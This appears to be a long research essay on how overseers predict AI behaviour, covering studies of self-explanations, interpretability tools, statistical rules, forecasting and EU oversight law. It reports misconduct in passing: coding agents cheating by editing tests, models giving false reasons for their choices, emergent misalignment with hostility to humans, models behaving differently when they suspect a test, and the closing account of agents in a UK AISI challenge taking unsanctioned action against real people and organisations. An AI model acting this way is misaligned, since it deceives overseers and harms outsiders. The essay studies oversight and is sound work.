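Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on short profiles from seven datasets. For example, a model might read that a man in his forties has a certain kind of chest pain and normal blood pressure, judge whether he has heart disease, and explain its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a second profile that differed in at most two features. Both profiles in each of the 7,000 pairs came from the same real data, which avoided impossible patients.

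Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the errors. Perfect prediction was impossible because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting its most likely answer would have given a normalised gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% from its explanations.

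Although explanations improved predictions on average, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation in 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one such case, a car would kill four men by going straight on or four women by swerving. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. An overseer who believed the explanation would have expected it to go straight on both times. The average normalised gain was 6.0% on dilemmas of this kind, compared with 42.8% on profiles of possible diabetes patients.

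These gains don't necessarily come from information a model has about itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family, such as GPT-5 or Gemma 3, that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell from 30–36% to 28–33%, a drop of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. A model's own explanation therefore contained some extra information about its behaviour, but another model's explanation provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

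Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar pattern when they compared several kinds of explanation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three small models answered a question about a passage, and the judge, GPT-5 mini, predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. Hong and Roth produced some of the explanations with a tool that alters parts of the passage and records how the answer changes. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly right predictions.

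| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning that the model wrote before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Justification that the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential single word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A plain statement that the model relied on a certain sentence was much more useful than a fluent rewording of the evidence. Reasoning written before the answer helped most, although it had no clear advantage in the earlier study of yes-or-no questions. In one case, the judge expected a model to give 1890 as the founding date of an "Office of Eastern Medicine". The judge then read in the model's reasoning that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, and correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

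That remark is about the passage, so it would help someone predict how any competent reader would respond. Most of the gain remained when the judge was given one model's reasoning and had to predict a different model. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of Llama 3 by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.2 points, so about three quarters of the benefit was help with the task. The other quarter may be information about the particular model, and an overseer who already knows the subject well has the most to gain from that part.

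### Explaining unexpected behaviour

The tests so far mostly used tidy questions that researchers had chosen. Overseers more often need an explanation after a model has done something odd, when the cause could be anything in a long prompt. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of such cases with an automated procedure called CHIVE.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum. The function takes two numbers, called max and min. It picks a random whole number from zero up to one less than max, then adds min. With 10 and 2 it therefore returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually said 2 to 9. The procedure investigated the error in four steps:

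1. The target model answered the same prompt 30 times.
2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the answers and picked out something unexpected. It also wrote a yes-or-no question for counting how often the behaviour occurred.
3. An agent changed one thing in the prompt at a time, collected another 30 answers after each change, and compared the rates. It typically ran 10 to 15 such experiments.
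4. A judge scored how well the experiments supported the agent's explanation.

Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers when the two parameters were named max and min. When the agent changed only those names, to a and b, just 1 answer in 30 was wrong. The explanation was that the names max and min had led Gemma to treat the two values as the ends of a range. When the agent used upper and lower, which also suggest a range, 57% of answers were wrong. The agent intervened on the prompt, so this evidence is causal.

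Even this explanation is not enough to make some predictions. When the agent added a comment to the code saying what each parameter really did, the error rate fell only from 87% to 73%. Somebody who knew that the names were misleading Gemma might have expected the comment to solve the problem.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that read a network's internal activity help an observer predict the results of such experiments. The observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the change would substantially alter how often the behaviour occurred. It could also query one of three tools. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another network's activity. A natural-language autoencoder describes the activity at a chosen word in free text. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity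 down into many features, each with a short label.

None of the tools helped. On 1,294 proposed changes for Gemma, the observer's concordance (0.5 is chance) was 0.814 with the conversation alone, 0.810 with the activation oracle, 0.808 with the natural-language autoencoder and 0.812 with the sparse autoencoder. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder, falling from 0.793 to 0.654.

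The tools' output did affect the observer's predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, the observer predicted more often that a change would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on changes that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on changes that had one. In one earlier run, the user had named nobody, but Gemma looked up a streamer called xqc because it had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The tool's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the observer concluded that Gemma had chosen xqc for being famous and wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

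The tools' output usually described both the feature that mattered and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. Of 479 changes that altered the behaviour, the cause was explicit in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only 3. For the rest, the observer had to infer the cause from concepts that appeared near each other, which is correlational evidence.

### Why the same tools found planted behaviours

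These results are surprising because the same kinds of tools had succeeded in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden habit or secret and an auditor tries to discover it. Such narrow training leaves something unusual in the network that a tool can find. For example, a model might learn to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The auditor can look for a concept that is active inside the network but absent from the prompt, and that concept is often the secret word.

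In the randomNum case, the names max and min were visible in the prompt, along with about 50 lines of other code. The observer needed to know which of these features caused the mistake, and a list of the concepts active inside the network doesn't show that. An overseer could therefore reasonably use such tools to search for a hidden objective, but shouldn't assume they will explain an ordinary failure.

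The tools can be defended as a way to suggest explanations for people to test, but language models can sometimes suggest the same explanations without them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Choosing between plausible explanations may therefore be harder than thinking of them.

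The negative result covers only three tools, all of which read a network's activity without changing it. Methods that trace or alter the computation might reveal more. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that intervene because these could come close to running the experiment itself. Nobody knows how accurate the best possible observer would be, since some effects may be impossible to predict. An overseer who can rerun the agent on a changed prompt doesn't need such a tool, and a full investigation cost only about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model. The tools would be most valuable for questions that no clean experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test, but their failure on cases with a known answer is a reason to trust them less on those questions.

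### Which explanations help which predictors

Karvonen and colleagues also tested the models' own explanations, which did not help any of five predictors. The tasks were very different from those of Mayne and colleagues, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. A patient's profile has a handful of named features, and the altered profile changes one or two, so any explanation that mentions which features count for or against heart disease is likely to be relevant. A long script or conversation has hundreds of features, and the model's explanation may not mention the one that changes.

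A model can also give the wrong cause for its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues describe a prompt that asked Qwen3-8B to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and wrote in its reasoning that the programme had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the programme to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. A reader who relied on the reasoning would have expected the order to make no difference.

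Tests that plant a known cause can give overly optimistic results, because everybody knows in advance which cause to look for. Researchers often add a hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and check whether the model's explanation cites the hint as an influence. According to Karvonen and colleagues, one training method improved results by 35 percentage points in this setting but by only 2 points on more general questions.

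The benefit of an explanation also depends on how much the predictor already knows. Weak predictors gain more because an explanation can help them with the task itself, as the two judges in the first study by Hong and Roth showed. Strong predictors usually understand the task already, so they need specific and accurate information about the model. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to explain their behaviour in the style of the investigating agent's reports. The resulting explanations were confident, detailed and often wrong, and they improved weak predictors' performance but worsened that of strong ones. Such explanations may therefore harm an experienced overseer's predictions more than a beginner's.

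Training the same models to predict their own behaviour worked better than training them to explain it. After training on tens of thousands of experimental results, they predicted the effects of new changes about as well as Opus 4.8 did. In a test with two small models trained on the same results, each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. This test gave no evidence of private self-knowledge, although Mayne and colleagues found a little. A record of experiments on a model seems at least as good a basis for prediction as the model's own account.

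Explanations will probably help overseers most when they state a condition that overseers can check. If an agent says "I edit a test only if it contradicts the task description", overseers can predict that it will leave the test alone when the two agree, and a few runs can show whether that is true. "I aimed for a robust solution" gives them hardly any basis for prediction, although it may sound just as good.

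### Model judges in place of people

Most of this evidence comes from language models predicting other language models, because testing people is slow and expensive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for instance, trains a second model of the same design to predict the first, and uses the second model's improvement to estimate how useful the explanations would be to humans.

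Chen and colleagues had found some support for using models in place of human readers. On yes-or-no questions about what an explanation implied, GPT-4's agreement with people was 0.486, compared with 0.504 between people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hong and Roth's study with volunteers instead asked for predictions of what a model would do, and the model judges gave the same yes-or-no answer as people only about 60% of the time. A model that can replace people in judging what an explanation implies may therefore not be a good substitute for them in predicting behaviour.

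*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows that judges can also score well while making little use of the explanations. The judges predicted how a small model would classify texts, such as whether a biography described a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. The researchers chose the texts so that the small model was right on half of them, so a judge that always gave the correct class would score 50%. On several datasets, judges scored above 70% with no explanation and no examples of the model's behaviour, so they must have predicted at least 40% of its errors.

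The judges seem to have classified the texts themselves and made some of the same mistakes as the model. This is projection, and it works better for them than for people because the judge and the model are both trained on text and may have trouble with the same cases. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. In one comparison, the first explanation linked dentists with teeth and dentistry, while the second listed scholarship and professors as signs against the class. Judges averaged 71.2% with either explanation. Telling judges to simulate the other model generally lowered their scores.

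Researchers can replace the class names with labels such as "Class 0" to stop judges from solving the task directly. Poché and colleagues found that this creates another shortcut. They wrote an explanation that named the class but contained nothing about how the model decides. A judge could use it to work out that Class 0 meant surgeon, and it scored higher than every real explanation of the same kind.

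These problems matter less if the overseer is a language model, since the tests then measure the kind of predictor that will do the job. The large gains that explanations give model judges are weak evidence that they would help human overseers. The only study here that directly compared people with and without explanations had 28 volunteers, used yes-or-no trivia questions and found a gain of two points. A better test would ask people to predict what an agent does in real work, include many cases where the agent does something unexpected, and give some participants an explanation that sounds good but contains no information about the agent.

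## Statistical rules, expert forecasters and institutions

Overseers who get little help from explanations could try to predict an AI system without understanding it, as institutions often do with people. A bank uses records of who repaid earlier loans to turn a few facts about a new applicant into a score, and lends to those who score high enough. Similarly, a driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour, and the learner may then drive alone for decades, because most people who pass drive well enough afterwards. Both rely on correlational models, which psychologists have compared with expert judgement for more than 70 years.

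### Rules against judgement

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making a prediction from the same facts about a person. An expert weighs the facts in the clinical method, while a fixed rule, such as a formula, combines them in the statistical method. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, he concluded that the studies available at the time strongly favoured the statistical method.

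Later studies mostly agree, although the advantage of rules is usually modest. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies on human health and behaviour. Rules were about 10% more accurate on average, and they did substantially better than experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. According to a summary quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, experts were more accurate in no more than 5% of 136 studies. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found rules only somewhat more accurate. Even when a rule is only as accurate as an expert, it usually costs less.

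A statistical rule can predict better than experts even when its weights haven't been optimised. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that when the University of Oregon chose graduate students in psychology, the admissions committee's ratings correlated at only 0.19 with the ratings teachers later gave the students, though this figure is based on just 23 students. Dawes then put each student's test score, earlier grades and college selectivity on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The totals correlated with the later ratings at 0.48.

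The table shows this comparison and three others from the same paper. Each figure is a correlation between predictions and outcomes. A regression finds the weights that best fit past cases, and the last column shows how well those weights predicted outcomes in new cases.

| What the judges predicted | Average judge | Formula copying the judge | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
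| Students' grades (80 judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (41 judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' later ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the regression in three of the four rows. A regression fits chance patterns in its data, and Dawes says it needs 15 to 20 past cases for each fact before it does better than equal weights. The psychiatric study had 861 patients and 11 facts about each, or about 78 patients per fact, while the studies of grades had 90 students and 10 facts, or 9 students per fact. Getting the weights slightly wrong also matters less than one might expect. If two facts are unrelated, two formulas, one counting the first fact double and the other the second, still give predictions that correlate at 0.80.

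Experts are still needed to decide which facts matter and to record them. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each sample and rated how severe the disease was. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features the doctors had recorded did. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and recording information but bad at combining it.

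A reviewer of coding agents could apply this by recording a few yes-or-no facts about every run, such as whether the agent edited a test, skipped a command it had been told to run, or reported a result that is not in its log. The reviewer would then read the runs with the most warning signs. With only a few dozen past runs to learn from, counting the signs is probably safer than fitting a weight to each.

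### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured a judge as looking at something hidden through a lens made of cues. An admissions officer cannot see how well a student will do, but can see test scores and grades. The cues are related to the outcome on one side of the lens and to the officer's prediction on the other. Researchers who later turned this picture into an equation fitted a weighted sum of the cues to each side:

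r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that predicts them best. It measures how predictable the outcome is from the cues.
- Rs is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. It measures how consistently the judge follows a formula.
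- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums, and measures how well the judge's weights match the right ones.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the outcomes and of the predictions that the two sums leave unexplained.

A judge with G = 0.9, Re = 0.7, Rs = 0.8 and C = 0 weights the cues nearly correctly but applies the weights unevenly, perhaps because of tiredness or the order of the cases. The correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.50. A formula that copies the judge's weights and applies them the same way every time has an Rs of 1, which raises the correlation to 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. The best formula also has the right weights and reaches 0.70. Most of the judge's shortfall therefore comes from inconsistency.

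The formulas in the table that copied judges also did better than the judges, and in the Illinois study this was true for every judge. But Dawes and a colleague tested formulas that gave the cues random weights, making sure only that each cue counted in the right direction. These formulas averaged 0.30, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.39 in the four comparisons, about the same as the copies in the first row and better than them in the other three. So the judges' particular weights added little, and the formulas did well because they were consistent and counted each cue in the right direction.

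A judge can make up for inconsistency by noticing something the formula leaves out, in which case C is above zero. The judge in the example would need a C of about 0.29 to match the formula that copies them, and about 0.46 to match the best formula.

Dawes discusses one apparent exception to the success of formulas that copy expert judges. Forty-three bank loan officers each saw five financial ratios for 60 firms and judged which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and the formulas copying them classified 72%. A reanalysis that rescaled the skewed ratios reversed the result, with the formulas outperforming 72% of the officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

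### Broken legs and other limits

Meehl gave the classic example of when to override a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare to appear in the formula, but anyone can see that he will probably stay at home.

Recognising this requires at least a simple causal model of how people get to a cinema. Similarly, an overseer might know from hundreds of runs that a coding agent's reports of passing tests are nearly always true. If the machine that runs the tests was down all morning, the overseer should disbelieve this morning's reports, even if there has never been such an outage before. A causal model can therefore identify exceptions to a rule based on correlations.

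People may treat too many cases as broken-leg exceptions. If a rule gives yes-or-no predictions and is right 90% of the time, reversing 20 of its predictions at random would, on average, make 18 right answers wrong and correct only two. Overriding the rule helps only if reviewers can pick out cases in which it is wrong more than half the time, which is more than five times its usual error rate. An institution can check whether its reviewers can do this by recording every override and its outcome. Dawes gives clinical psychologists similar advice, because people remember the cases in which their hunch beat the formula and forget the others.

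Rules also do badly when the outcome is hard to predict from any available facts. Dawes describes a formula that correlated at 0.4 with later ratings, compared with 0.2 for the committee. A dean was unimpressed, saying, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the dean was assuming, without evidence, that somebody could predict what the formula missed.

The Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, supports his reply. The 160 teams in this contest predicted how American children and their families were doing when the children were 15. They had almost 13,000 facts about each of more than 4,000 families, from surveys that began when the children were born. The best entries accounted for about a fifth of the variation in school grades and in material hardship, and about a twentieth of the variation in four other outcomes, such as eviction. Complex machine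 learning methods did only slightly better than a formula that used four facts.

A small gain over a simple rule can still be worth having. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film takings. But the sports gain does not look small beside the gain from knowing how good the two teams were. That knowledge improved a forecast by 0.8 percentage points, and the market added another 0.4.

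A rule can also become less reliable when the population changes. Suppose a check flags 80% of the runs in which an agent cheats and 5% of the honest ones. If the agent cheats in 10% of its runs, 64% of the flagged runs involve cheating. If an update lowers the cheating rate to 1%, the check still flags the same share of each kind of run, but only 14% of the flagged runs involve cheating. An institution can correct for this if it knows the new rate.

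The check has a worse problem if the update changes how the agent cheats. A check that looks for edited tests will miss an agent that now writes the expected answers into the program. Developers can cause this change themselves by using the check in training, since an agent can score well by avoiding the signs the check looks for.

### Forecasts of what AI systems can do

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, expected too little progress, as did the general public. AI researchers also underestimated progress, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

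Some errors were very large. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054, but AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have much effect on employment or economic output.

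Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he often forecast a point halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A simple rule that extended the recent trend would have beaten him on both benchmarks he discusses, much as simple formulas beat admissions committees.

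This is weaker evidence for trend-following than the same number of independent forecasts would be. Benchmark scores and revenue both depend partly on how fast AI improves, so the forecasts tended to be wrong together. If progress had slowed, the cautious forecasters would have been more accurate.

The forecasts that Todd scored all concern ability, revenue or the spread and economic effects of AI, not conduct such as how often coding agents would cheat. Researchers can forecast ability by extending a long, steady trend in scores on the same scale, but conduct has no such trend. The comparisons described earlier differ even on whether more capable models cheat more.

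### Forecasts of how AI systems will behave

Experts have made far fewer checkable forecasts of how models behave. One exception is a survey about emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code makes it express hostility to humans. Before publishing this result, the researchers who found it showed other researchers a long list of possible findings and asked how surprising each would be. The list mixed the real results with other plausible ones so that respondents could not tell which had happened.

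Owain Evans, one of the discoverers, said respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans (quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*). After publication, several people said the result was obvious. Evans told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he knew of no theory that had predicted it.

The survey protects well against hindsight bias, because respondents gave their ratings without knowing the results. But Evans calls it "a little survey", and surprise ratings can't be scored for accuracy as probabilities can. The discoverers may also have run the survey because the result had surprised them, so it can't show how often experts misjudge AI conduct in general. Like Milgram's forecasters, the respondents knew their field well but had never seen this particular situation.

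In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of question into a test with more than 5,000 items, which they gave to AI systems rather than people. Each item named a language model, a set of training examples and a kind of misconduct, such as flattering the user. The forecaster estimated the probability that training the model on those examples would clearly increase the misconduct. The researchers then trained the models to find out. They tested forecasters on five models more capable than any used to develop the forecasting methods, and misconduct increased in about 22% of those cases.

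They asked 17 leading models to make the forecasts directly. The models' concordance was between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A simple formula with four inputs reached 0.80. The inputs were:

- how often this kind of misconduct had increased in earlier training runs
- how strongly the examples pushed towards this misconduct, as rated by an AI system that had read them
- how strongly they pushed towards any kind of misconduct, from the same ratings
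- how often the model already misbehaved in this way

When Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol combine the same four numbers, its concordance was almost as high, at 0.785. But its probabilities were much worse, with a Brier score of 0.206, against 0.134 for the formula and about 0.172 for answering "22%" every time. Dawes had recommended the same division of labour for people, with the expert reading and coding the material and a formula adding up the results.

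The formula predicted answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not match a model's behaviour in real use. Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from ordinary training data. The resulting models usually gave better multiple-choice answers but did not clearly improve in open-ended conversations. The study covered only training on sets of 1,000 examples, not the reinforcement learning that produces much of the cheating in coding agents.

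### Test results as actuarial tables

Overseers usually need to predict the behaviour of a model that has already been tested. They can use the test results as an insurer uses a life table, which gives the share of people of each age who die within a year. An insurer can price 10,000 policies from this table without knowing who will die or why. If a model cheated in 5 of 100 runs of a safety evaluation, the overseer can expect it to cheat in about 5% of runs on similar tasks under the same instructions, and can plan how many runs to check.

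A rate based on 100 runs is imprecise. If five of them show cheating, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1.6% to 11.3%. Even if no run shows cheating, the true rate may be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without cheating is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 300 clean runs rule out rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but 100,000 runs in real use could still include up to about 1,000 cheats.

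The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 300 runs were 10 attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the model either always or never cheats on a given task. The overseer then has only 30 independent observations, and the model could still cheat on nearly 10% of new tasks.

A model's overall rate of cheating also depends on the mix of tasks. If it cheats on 10% of hard tasks and 1% of easy ones, a test with equal numbers of each will show a rate of 5.5%. In a job where only one task in ten is hard, the expected rate is 1.9%. Actuaries make this kind of adjustment when they apply a table to a group with a different mix of ages. The adjustment works only if the rates for hard and easy tasks stay the same in the new job. To judge whether they will, an overseer needs some idea of what causes the cheating.

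*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a model's misalignment rate depends on who or what judges the answers, the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned, and which prompts the testers choose. In the original experiments on emergent misalignment, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on one set of questions and about 6% on another set that the researchers had fixed in advance. Models with similar overall rates can also misbehave in quite different ways. A low overall rate can conceal a large increase in one kind of misconduct, so a company that wants to know whether an agent will delete files needs a separate rate for that behaviour.

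Test rates are poor evidence of how a model will behave when conditions change. A rate measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another. GPT-5's cheating rate, for example, was 92% under one prompt and 1% under another. Test rates may also differ from rates in real use if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

AI systems differ from insured people in two further ways. Human mortality changes slowly, so last year's life table is still useful, but a developer can replace a model for all its users in a day. Deaths are also mostly independent, so an insurer that expects 100 in a year will usually see between 80 and 120. But copies of one model have the same weights, so an update to software they all use could trigger the same fault in thousands of them at once. An overseer should therefore keep some protection against many simultaneous failures, even if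 the average failure rate is low.

### AI systems as forecasters of experiments

When no table covers a planned change, an institution can run an experiment, which takes time, or ask a forecaster. AI systems are now among the best forecasters of world events. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In another series of contests, ten professional forecasters were still ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead had shrunk in two years from 11.3 points per question to 0.26, a difference that could easily be chance.

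An overseer more often needs to know what effect a change will have. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, tested GPT-4 on this kind of question using 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. In each experiment, different groups read different messages and answered the same questions. GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample of Americans would answer after reading each message. The researchers took the difference between the simulated groups as the predicted effect and compared it with the real one.

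GPT-4's predictions for 469 effects correlated strongly with the results and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues with slightly fewer participants, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just remembering published results. It did less well on a second set of very large studies, where it was about as accurate as experts' pooled forecasts.

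GPT-4 was much better at ranking the effects than at estimating their size. Bickley, an economist who commented on the study, notes that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. If the exaggeration is consistent, a researcher can correct much of it by halving every prediction. Bickley also notes that averaging human and AI forecasts worked better than using either alone.

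Researchers have also tested whether current models can predict machine learning experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had language models propose 288 changes to programs that learn tasks such as recognising dog breeds. They ran each change and measured how much the program's score rose or fell. Five leading models predicted the new score from the program, its old score and the proposed change. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and its predictions shared 49% of their variation with the results. It did much better on some tasks (94% for spotting abusive comments) than on others (39% for dog breeds).

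Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of large changes. When a change moved the score by two units (a unit being the typical spread of results on that task), Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. But any sensible forecaster who is unsure will predict less than the most extreme results. People who use a forecast don't yet know the result, so they need to know what usually follows a prediction of a given size. The line that Bansal and colleagues fitted has a slope of 0.61, and from their published figures the slope in the other direction is 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.80. A predicted gain of one unit was therefore followed by a real gain of about 0.8 on average. The same calculation gives between 0.6 and 0.75 for the other four models. Users should therefore shrink these forecasts too, though less than GPT-4's forecasts of social experiments.

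Other studies suggest that predictions based on language models are less reliable when conditions are new or several causes interact. *The AI interviewer* describes a project that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of people. The project reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one change depends on another. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, studied statistical models that predict human behaviour from language models' representations of text. Some gave wildly wrong predictions in new experimental conditions, and a few reversed the true relationship. Standard checks had not revealed the problem.

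A model may also be able to identify how something could happen without being able to predict whether it will. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six now-old models about scientific advances made after their training data ended. GPT-5.4 picked from four options the method that researchers had used 79% of the time. It correctly predicted whether a described advance would happen by a certain date 49% of the time, whereas always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

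AI forecasters are probably most useful to overseers for ranking possible changes before any experiments are run. Under a simple statistical model used by Bansal and colleagues, the change that Opus 5.5 ranks highest would achieve about 70% of the gain from the best change. An overseer with twenty possible instructions for a coding agent, and time to test only three, could let a model choose which to test. However, nobody has shown that models can rank instructions by their effect on cheating as well as they rank changes to a program. The overseer would learn from the tests whether the model had chosen well, and would have three more entries for their table.

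## What oversight requires of the overseer's predictions

Statistical rules and AI forecasters can supply some of the predictions that oversight needs. A person or institution still has to decide what an agent may do, and often decides from an impression of what the agent is like. The evidence on how people form such impressions suggests an argument about where oversight is likely to fail:

1. An overseer must predict what an AI system will do in new situations, and after changes that the overseer makes.
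2. People often make such predictions from past correlations, from character traits, or from what they or other people would do.
3. These predictions fail when the situation changes, when training acts on the sign that the overseer watches, and when the agent responds to being watched.
4. Oversight that rests on intuitive prediction is therefore weakest where it matters most.

### What European law expects

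The EU's AI Act assumes that overseers can make such predictions. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers to understand a system's "relevant capacities and limitations" and to watch for anomalies and unexpected performance. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, override it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

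Several of these requirements depend on prediction, although none mentions it. An overseer can identify performance as unexpected only by comparing it with what they expected. Knowing a limitation, such as a tendency to misread CVs with career breaks, means knowing what the system will probably do with the next such CV. However, the duty to "enable" understanding falls on the provider, who might meet it with a good manual even if the overseer's predictions are poor.

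Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that the EU adopted a delay in June. The rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those embedded in products from 2 August 2028. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the delay allows time to prepare technical standards and leaves the substance of the Act's framework unchanged. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules.

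### Watching and stopping

An overseer might try to watch the agent and stop it when something goes wrong, without predicting what it will do. A fuse protects a house this way, since nobody has to predict what will overload the circuit.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, shows how far this can work. In July 2026 the Institute gave several models a hacking challenge, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times, with some safety filters disabled and the models given access to the open internet. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. But Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security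 Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the agents' actions had begun three days earlier, on 25 July.

To notice misconduct, an overseer must decide which signs to watch for, and that decision depends on what they expect the agent to do. Leaving internet access open also relied on a prediction about how the models would behave. The Institute had not thought it necessary to tell models with alignment training to avoid deceiving people, and Cyber Daily quotes it as admitting that the conduct reached "an extent and severity we did not anticipate".

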